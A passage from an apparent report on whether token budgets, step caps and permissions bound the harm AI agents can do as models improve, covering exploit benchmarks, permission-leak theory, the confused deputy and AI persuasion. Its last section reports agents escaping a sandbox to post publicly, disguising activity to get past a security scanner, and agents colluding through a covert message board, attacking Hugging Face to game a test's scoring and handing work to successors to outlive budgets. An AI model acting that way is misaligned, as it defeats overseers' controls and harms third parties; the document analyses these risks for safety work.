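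Step counts work in a similar way. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that use ordinary computer programs, about 21% of the tasks that people find easy took agents 150 steps or fewer, and none of the tasks that people find hard did. But the time people need for a task was a poorer guide to whether agents would succeed, because agents also failed many tasks that people find quick and easy.

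*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, gives two reasons why an agent may need a bigger budget. A task twice as long takes about twice as much work, for an agent as for a person. Near the limit of its skill, however, an agent needs more and more compute for each further improvement. The post's author expects more capable AIs to do the ordinary work with somewhat less compute and to reach these diminishing returns later. On this view, a stronger agent gains most on tasks where the old one was using a lot of compute to make up for a lack of skill, and less on tasks where the budget was too small for the amount of work.

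A token budget thus roughly limits how long an agent's plans can be. It doesn't cap the harm an agent can do, because the 30-million-token minimum applies to the models AISI tested, and AISI expects that such minimums may change as models improve. It also doesn't protect against harm that takes little work. The agent that pays suppliers needs no more tokens to send 50 payments to a fraudster than to send 50 to real suppliers, so any budget that lets it do its job also allows the theft. A budget is more useful against long schemes the agent might attempt by email, such as building trust with a director over many messages.

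Tightening an agent's token budget reduces the risk of an attack less than a company might hope. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers tests it ran with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the report's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. At that rate, a company whose agent had a 30% chance of carrying out some attack would have to cut the agent's budget to a twenty-fifth to bring the chance down to 5%, and few agents could still do their normal work after such a cut.

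Whether the budget is set in tokens or dollars also matters. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and no run cost as much as $60. A company might consider $60 a modest allowance for a difficult task, yet it would have paid for attacks that no model could complete on a few million tokens. If token prices keep falling, the same dollar cap buys more tokens each year. Docker's sample configuration caps tokens as well as cost, which avoids this problem as long as the run reaches the token cap first.

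In some kinds of work, a larger budget adds very little, however capable the agent. McFadyen and colleagues found that every model levelled off on medical questions within the usual 16,000 tokens, and that raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens on one set of software repairs increased success by only 0.3 percentage points. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra gained nothing from higher reasoning effort when it had to organise scattered information. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving on four benchmarks as the budget rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though with diminishing gains. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can by running a program, and least where feedback is weak or slow. It may therefore help less with deceiving a colleague by email, where an agent might wait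 hours to find out whether the deception had worked.

### Fixed steps and fixed time

Two benchmarks from May 2026 compare models under limits other than tokens. In both, the agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, called an exploit.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave each model 300 turns. A turn is one round of thinking and one tool call, so the cap is a step count in the sense used here. They capped turns because prices differed tenfold between models, so a cap in dollars would penalise the expensive ones, and a cap in hours would penalise models whose provider was slow that day. The test covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code in web pages in the Chrome browser. Chrome's makers had already fixed all the flaws, and the agent received the fix along with the faulty version. The scoring levels ranged from reaching the faulty code to running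 any program the agent chose inside V8, which amounts to taking over the engine.

Eight publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often crashed the program. None took over the engine in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, with the same tools and the same 300 turns, took over the engine on 18 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley checked the results.

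Mythos Preview's results show that 300 turns were enough for the attack, but the eight public models lacked the skill to carry it out within that limit. A developer who had tested only those eight could easily have concluded that the turn limit was keeping the engine safe.

The second benchmark limits time. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave agents two hours for each of 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system. An agent succeeded if it ran code that it should have had no power to run, retrieved a secret as proof, and did so through the intended flaw. The main results, with standard defences switched off and the models' own safeguards disabled, include these:

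| Model | Successful exploits out of 898 | Average minutes per task | Average model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 66.7 | 285.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 14.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 103.5 | 443.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 69.8 | 375.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 102.1 | 289.3 |

Mythos Preview produced more than ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. It spent longer on each task but made almost the same number of calls, so a cap on calls would have limited both models about equally. GPT-5.5 produced more than twice as many exploits as GPT-5.4, in less time and with fewer calls. On average, none of these agents used the full two hours. Opus 4.6 stopped after little more than an hour on average and had usually failed, so the time limit often cannot have been the obstacle.

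The estimated cost of all 898 attempts, divided by the number of successes, was about $1,300 per exploit for Opus 4.6, $423 for GPT-5.4 and $259 for GPT-5.5. The same sum would therefore have bought about 60% more exploits with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 cost more per attempt.

Opus 4.7 is the exception, since it was newer than Opus 4.6 but did worse. It spent only about 14 minutes on each task. It did better than most other Claude models in a later test on financial software, so it may have declined or abandoned many of the tasks here. If so, its low total reflects its willingness more than its ability, and a different prompt or a slightly different version might change the result. Switching on the standard defences substantially reduced the agents' success but did not eliminate it.

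The strict definition of success counts only runs in which the agent used the intended flaw. That matters for a fair benchmark, but it leaves out some of the harm, because the owner of an attacked system would not care which flaw the agent had used. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, also counts runs in which an agent obtained the secret through a different flaw. Including them raises Mythos Preview's total from 157 to 226 and Opus 4.6's from 15 to 36.

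Later models have gone further, though the limits they worked under are less clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it does not give the turn budget. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a similar test from 20 flaws that became public between June and August. On that test, Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer output tokens, which implies that its lead would be wider under a tight token cap.

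Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI on real software and devices with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less, assuming the same price per token for both models. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. On separate tasks that involved evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, so Astra's large overall gain did not extend to every relevant skill.

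### Harm in money

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of the damage they do. SCONE-bench, which Xiao, Killian and colleagues built with Anthropic in 2025, measures the damage in dollars. It uses 405 smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money without human involvement. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, and real attackers robbed all 405 between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the agent works on a simulated copy of the blockchain as it was before the theft and has 60 minutes to write a program that profits at the contract's expense. The researchers convert the profit to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the theft.

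Some models' training data might have included accounts of the older thefts, so the main comparison used only contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended. Within a year, the share of these flaws that agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, and the simulated theft rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million. The $4.6 million combines the best results of three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Opus 4.5 alone took $3.7 million, from 13 of 20 contracts. Because the time limit stayed the same, this is close to a direct measurement of how much more harm agents can do within a fixed limit as they improve.

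However, the limit applied to each attempt, and every model had eight attempts at each contract, with only the best counted. An agent with a 10% chance of success in one attempt has about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. A company that caps each run but lets users start unlimited runs leaves a similar gap in its rules. Capping the number of attempts would restrain newer models less than older ones. Xiao and colleagues found that the benefit of repeated runs had shrunk over the year, and McFadyen and colleagues found a similar trend when they split a fixed number of tokens among ten separate attempts.

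The agents also became more efficient over four generations of Claude models. The median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%, so the same token budget could produce about 3.4 times as many exploits. The caption to one of the researchers' charts gives a fall of 65.8% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, which would mean 2.9 times as many. Both gains are small compared with the roughly 900-fold increase in the money taken. Most of that increase came from exploiting contracts that earlier models could not exploit, and from taking more money from each.

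One flaw shows the second effect on its own. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited it, so they would score equally on a count of successes. But GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 looked for other places where the same flaw applied and took money from those too. The company that pays suppliers could face the same problem. If its agent found one colleague who approved payments without checking them, a stronger agent might look for every colleague who did the same, rather than exploiting the lapse once as a weaker agent might.

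These dollar totals depend heavily on two contracts, which account for 92% of the value that agents took from the 19 they exploited in the main comparison. Without them, the total would be about $370,000 instead of $4.6 million. The smaller total is still more than 70 times the $5,000 taken a year earlier, so the growth does not depend entirely on those two contracts, but the researchers' estimate that the theft doubled every 1.3 months is fragile. A model that missed one of the two would have looked far less dangerous.

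The benchmark also contains only contracts that attackers had already stolen from, so it is a poor guide to what an agent would find in other contracts. Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, again in simulation, on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which leaves an average profit of only $109 per flaw. But a spending cap of a few dollars per run would not have stopped either theft, because most of the cost went on contracts where the agent found nothing.

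Cheng and colleagues repeated the main test in May 2026 with 12 contracts that attackers had robbed since the start of the year. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The dollar totals can't be compared with those from the earlier 60-minute tests, because the new contracts held different amounts of money. Other comparisons with those tests are uncertain because, although each model again had eight attempts, the post does not give a time limit for the rerun. Comparing models within the rerun is sounder, and Mythos Preview's lead came largely from exploiting every contract while the others missed some. Cheng and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, based on a handful of models released within about half a year.

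Xiao and colleagues studied 48 smart contracts that attackers stole from in 2025 and found almost no correlation between the complexity of the code and the amount lost. The losses depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time. This weakens the idea that the most harmful action is usually the hardest to find. In smart contracts, at least, an agent of moderate skill may be able to steal a large sum by exploiting a simple flaw.

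The money within reach also limits how much the harm can grow, however capable the agents become. That limit is the sum a single contract holds or, when many contracts share a flaw, the sum they hold together. Mythos Preview has already exploited every contract in the rerun, so a stronger model could raise the total only by taking more of the money that their flaws expose.

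## What a fixed set of permissions allows a stronger agent to do

With a fixed set of permissions, as with a fixed budget, a stronger agent can achieve more than a weaker one because the same action can have very different results. The agent that pays suppliers is allowed to read invoices and send email, whichever model it runs on. A stronger model can work out more from an invoice and write a more effective email, although the email's effect also depends on who reads it.

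### Knowledge

Typing a password into a login page is the same action whether the password is right or wrong, but only an agent that knows the password gains access. A company that wants to judge what its permissions allow therefore needs some idea of how much an agent gains from each additional thing it learns.

Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability, and an agent can flip the switch or leave it alone. If the agent cannot see the lamp, the chance that the lamp ends up on is 50% whatever the agent does. If the agent can see the lamp, it can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off, so one bit of observation gives it one bit of control.

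One possible generalisation is that observing some number of extra bits lets an agent perform at most that many extra bits of optimization. Testing this conjecture requires a slightly different measure from the ranking of outcomes described earlier. The agent receives a long random string of zeros and ones as its goal and acts, and we measure how many bits of the goal an onlooker could recover from the result. The agent's control over the outcome is the highest number of bits that any policy can achieve. For the lamp, it is zero bits without observation and one bit with it.

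The conjecture is false. One counterexample is a file in which an agent can write a one-million-bit message only if it also enters a random 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the file stays blank. An agent that guesses has one chance in 2^50 (about one in a quadrillion) of being right, so on average it conveys about a billionth of a bit (2^−50 × 1,000,000). An agent that knows the password conveys about a million bits. Knowing those 50 bits multiplies the agent's control by 2^50, whereas the conjecture would have allowed it only 50 more bits of control.

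When an agent in the same example works out part of the password, each further bit it learns halves the number of remaining possibilities and so doubles its control.

| Bits of the password known | Average control with one attempt | Chance of getting in within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about a billionth of a bit | about one in a trillion |
| 30 | just under 1 bit | 0.1% |
| 40 | about 977 bits | 98% |
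| 45 | 31,250 bits | 100% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 bits | 100% |

An older model that could infer 30 of the 50 bits would look harmless in almost any test. If a newer model could infer ten more, it would nearly always get in within the same cap of 1,000 attempts.

The 50-bit password in the example has a large effect only because somebody built a file that it opens, and the agent must also know what it opens. This is a good reason not to expect large effects from just any small fact an agent learns. It is less reassuring about companies, which deliberately use account numbers and approval codes so that a few characters can release a large sum.

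Greater capability helps an agent only if it can infer something useful from what it is permitted to read. If a company generates a password at random and the agent can read nothing that depends on it, even the strongest model can only guess. At the other extreme, any model can use a password that someone has left in an email it can read. A stronger agent gains most between these extremes, when it has to piece useful facts together from many documents. From a year of invoices, for example, it might work out which manager approves payments, when she is usually away and how a genuine request to her is worded.

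### What a limit on information can and cannot bound

A theorem about control seems at first to rule out the password example. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd asked how far a controller can reduce a system's entropy, which measures uncertainty about the system's state in bits. They compared a controller that acts without looking (open-loop control) with one that observes the system first (closed-loop control), and proved that

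ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

A controller that observes a system can reduce the system's entropy by at most ΔH_open + I(X; C), where ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without observation and I(X; C) is the number of bits the controller has gathered about the system. Each bit gathered therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed whole with constant total entropy. Any entropy the system loses must therefore either appear elsewhere or be offset by the information the controller gathered. Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the result with a controller that can only flip a two-state system or leave it alone, as in the lamp example. The controller can remove all the uncertainty about the system's state, up to one bit, if it observes that state first, but none if it doesn't.

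The theorem and the password example are compatible because entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, not how much it matters. Suppose anyone who enters a 50-bit code can withdraw $1 million from an account. The money will almost certainly stay there while nobody knows the code, and it is certainly gone once a thief has used the code. The entropy is close to zero in both cases, so the theft barely reduces it, even though the loss is $1 million. Similarly, the file in the password example would almost certainly have stayed blank without the agent, so the agent that knows the password chooses the contents without making them more certain.

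Touchette and Lloyd point out that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also leaves controllers that exploit memory, learning and adaptation to future work, and an AI agent uses at least memory. Even a few dozen bits are enough to do harm if they are the right ones. A company therefore cannot use the theorem to derive a limit on the harm an agent can do from a cap on how much it may read.

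### Combinations of permitted actions

An agent can also get more from its permissions by combining them, as Muruaga pointed out. Take an invented case in which Sam is planning a surprise party for Joe and keeps the plan in a file. An AI agent is helping with the catering. The file system has two rules:

- The owner of a file may let anyone read it.
- Anyone who can read a file may copy it, and then owns the copy.

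Sam wants to keep the plan from Joe, so he lets only the agent read it.

| Step | Who can read the plan | Who can read the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sam lets the agent read the plan | Sam, the agent | There is no copy yet |
| The agent copies the plan | Sam, the agent | The agent |
| The agent lets Joe read the copy | Sam, the agent | The agent, Joe |

The rules permit every step, and Joe never gains access to Sam's file. Someone who checked only whether Joe could open it would find nothing wrong, but Joe now knows about the party. The agent might have meant no harm and put the copy in a folder open to the whole office so that the caterers could find it.

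This leak takes the agent two steps, so a weak agent could cause it. Longer sequences are harder to find. An agent with 12 permitted actions has 144 possible two-step sequences, which a careful administrator could check in an afternoon, but about 430 million eight-step sequences. If the only harmful sequence is eight steps long, the administrator may miss it and an older agent may never come across it, but an agent that plans well could find it deliberately.

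Computer scientists call this the safety problem. In its classic form, the problem is to determine whether a right, such as permission to read a file, can ever reach someone who should not have it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists that user's or program's rights over that object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys users and objects. A system is unsafe for a given right if some sequence of commands would enter that right in a cell that did not have it before. The analysis has to leave out trusted people, because they could always share what they have access to, which would make the answer trivially yes.

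Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every permission system whether a right can leak. Their proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and changes its internal state as it goes. Each cell is a user who owns the user representing the next cell. A user's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's current state. Each move of the machine corresponds to a command that checks and changes these rights, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new user. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary permission system is safe from such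 leaks.

The problem can be solved in more restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues showed that it is decidable when every command makes only one change to the table, though they called such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the 1976 analysis of these systems and gave a corrected proof. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented another system in 1976, in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

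Real computers have finite memory, so in principle their safety is always decidable, but deciding it may take too long to be practical. Harrison and colleagues showed that even for systems that can't create new users or objects, the general problem is among the hardest solvable with a moderate amount of memory. The time required probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.

They observed that in the single-change systems, anyone can prove that a leak exists by listing the commands that cause it. The list is short, though it may be hard to find. They thought it probable that there is no equally short way, in general, to prove that a system has no leak. An agent needs to find only one harmful sequence, while a company has to rule out all of them. A more capable agent should find more leaks, although no agent can have a method that finds every leak in every system, because the theorem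 applies to agents too.

These results describe the worst cases, and ordinary permission lists can be easier to check. If an agent has six tools and cannot create accounts or pass on its access, for example, a program can often search all the combinations that matter. Agents that can create files, change sharing settings or start other agents are closer to the general problem. Even a perfect check would cover only the rights in the table. Joe can learn about the party from a calendar entry he can already read, such as "cake for Joe, 6 pm", without gaining a new right.

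### The confused deputy

An agent that lacks a permission may be able to get a program that has it to act on the agent's behalf. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare, so the company had given it permission to write files in the compiler's directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

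The customer never had permission to access the billing file. Hardy attributes the fault to the fact that the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare but no way to indicate which it was using for a given action. His remedy was to replace file names with tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Computer scientists call such a token a capability, which is unrelated to the capability of an AI model. The compiler would have used Tymshare's token for the statistics and the customer's token for the debugging output, and the customer would have had no token for the billing file.

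The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct. It became unsafe when the company gave the compiler its extra permission, and to notice this someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, a new permission that looks harmless can change what an agent can do with its old ones, even if those have caused no trouble for a year.

The agent that pays suppliers can be either the deputy or the customer in such a case. It is the deputy when a prompt injection in an invoice gets it to misuse the company's authority to make payments. A stronger model might do better than a weak one in that role, because it may be more likely to notice that a supplier has no authority to give it orders. The agent is the customer when it sends requests to a reporting tool, a booking system or another agent with broader access than its own. This can let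 it cause things that its own permissions would not allow it to do directly. Finding such a deputy, and the request that will work on it, takes knowledge and planning.

This also limits what companies can expect from least privilege, the most common advice on permissions. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes it the first of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Removing permissions that a task doesn't need reduces the number of possible combinations, but an agent can still do harm by combining the permissions the task does need. The agent in the party example needed to read the plan, and probably needed to share files with the caterers as well.

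### Acting through people

A colleague who acts on an agent's email is a deputy too, because they use their own authority to do what the agent asks. If the supplier company's agent emails a director and persuades her to approve a large transfer, she makes it with her own authority, so the agent's permission to send email doesn't limit how much money can be moved. How much harm an agent can do through the people who read its emails depends partly on how persuasive it is.

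The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

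The human persuaders had strong incentives. The selected members of the public in the table below ranked in the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed how their earlier conversations had gone and what the AI would have written in their place.

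| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI average. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well for both humans and AI, whether or not the claims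 were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

Restricting length and speed made the AI less persuasive, but it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The length limit was an instruction in the prompt, which the models followed only loosely, and the researchers had to adjust the target every day to get the right average. A company that wanted such a limit would need software outside the model to enforce it.

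The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

These results may not apply directly to a company's staff. The participants were paid survey volunteers talking to strangers, and giving a pound to charity is a much smaller decision than making a large bank transfer. A director can also telephone the supposed supplier before she approves anything. Most of the AI's effect on attitudes also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. This fading matters a great deal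 for politics but less for fraud, because the agent needs the director to agree only once.

### Whether stronger models persuade better

Those experiments compare AI with people. A company changing its model would want to know how a stronger AI compares with a weaker one, and the evidence points to smaller gains in persuasion than in cybersecurity. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. The models differed by a factor of more than 10,000 in effective training compute, the amount of computation used to build them, which is a rough measure of capability.

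Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion per conversation. The increase was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had given identical further training. It was 0.32 points, with a margin of error that easily includes zero, among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained further using their own methods. At the overall rate, a model trained with 100 times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive than they were.

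How a developer finishes training a model can affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. In the same study, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a system to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose a small open model's replies raised that model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A company could therefore get a noticeably more persuasive agent by installing a model that was no more capable in general.

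Other studies do little to settle the matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between older and newer families of models, but it had only three to five studies of each, too few to rule out a difference. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of four models and Grok 4 the least. It also found that telling models to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall, which casts some doubt on whether the number of claims generally explains an AI's advantage.

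All these comparisons between models concern opinions, which may be a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. So we can't infer from larger models' modest gains in changing opinions how much better they would be, if at all, at persuading someone to approve a payment.

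The experiments also leave out much of what a capable agent could do with email. The researchers assigned each persuader a listener and a topic, whereas an agent inside a company could choose whom to write to, when, and about what. It could learn from the invoices which details would make a request look genuine. Doing this well takes knowledge and planning, and models may well differ more in those than in how persuasive they are in a single conversation.

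The harm an agent can do also depends on how many people it can write to. Suppose it needs one colleague to approve a fraudulent transfer, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of agreeing. Its chance of success is about 0.5% if it writes to five colleagues and about 18% if it writes to 200. A more persuasive agent that tripled each colleague's chance of agreeing would succeed about 1.5% of the time with five colleagues and 45% with 200. These figures assume that each colleague decides independently. But one suspicious reader could warn the others, so an agent that wrote to everyone might do worse than one that picked the right five.

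## Limits that held only while agents gave up: cases from 2026

The harm ceiling covers only policies that obey a limit, so it gives no guarantee about an agent that gets past it. In 2026, OpenAI and AISI reported agents that got past their limits or acted in ways testers had not foreseen. In some cases, earlier agents had worked under the same limits without trouble.

### Why a weak limit can look like a sound one

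A limit holds by design if no agent can cross it, however capable. For example, no agent can spend more than $10 from a prepaid card that holds $10. A limit holds by inability if there is a way past it that the agents tried so far have not found, because they lacked the skill or stopped looking. Such a limit can fail without anyone changing it if an agent searches better or longer.

Test records may not show which kind of limit a company has. Suppose the software that enforces the supplier company's $1,000 maximum has a fault that would let a larger payment through. In 300 tests, the old agent sometimes asks for a larger payment, is refused, reports the refusal and moves on. The company's log shows no payment above $1,000, just as it would if the software had no fault.

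An agent that makes more attempts is more likely to get past a limit, just as writing to more colleagues makes it more likely to find one who will approve a fraudulent transfer. If each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of working, an agent that gives up after a few attempts will almost never get through, but one that makes 1,000 attempts will get through about 63% of the time. A capable agent may do better than this because it can learn from each failure. If the limit holds by design, no number of attempts will work. A cap on steps helps other limits hold by keeping the number of attempts small.

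### An agent that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and gave to a limited number of staff. When earlier models ran into the restrictions of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

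In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's own instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those. The sandbox should have blocked the submission. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

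OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, but it also writes that earlier models did not manage to find a weakness, so they may also have lacked the skill. Either way, their failures had made the sandbox look stronger than it was. The harm was slight. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure could not be undone, which would have mattered much more if the model had posted customer data.

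In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised what it was doing, though it said openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting round the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in a series can look acceptable even when the series leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A control that judges one action at a time cannot detect where the actions are leading.

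OpenAI paused access to the model and made four kinds of change before restoring it:

- It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

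When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command to stop every process the model could stop on one machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low severity was partly luck. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

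These changes are useful because they make the model less likely to test a limit and people more likely to notice if it does, but none of them makes the sandbox hold by design.

### The same network with a stronger attacker

OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects of skill and persistence. A test in which the tester orders the attack largely removes willingness as a factor. AISI spent five months building such a test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier exercises, it had no planted route for an attacker. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the simulated company's research systems.

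Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the range, while GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A spending cap of $200 per run would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes but allowed at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

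The network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one. It had automated protection but no security staff to respond, AISI had switched off one set of Windows defences for technical reasons, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. AISI also found that a fault in the network's router had given the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. If that fault was already there when Sol made its attempts, Sol's failures did not reveal it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, which in effect means resetting limits after a finding like this.

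### Limits set for each agent separately

A limit on each agent may also fail because the agents act together. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test in which an agent turns a known software flaw into a working attack. It meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not produce the required attack. While looking for a way to cheat, they noticed signs of one another in a service they all used to install software. One agent turned part of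 that service into a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring software worked so that they could fool it. The agents assumed that the software would check how each of them had obtained its answer, but METR understands that OpenAI's version did not.

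Each agent's budget limited that agent but not the group. As its computing budget ran down, the agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR found that some agents recruited others that had little budget left, persuading them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks but would inform the rest of the group. Cooperation made longer plans possible, and also new kinds of plans, because an agent working alone has little reason to run an experiment that ends its own run.

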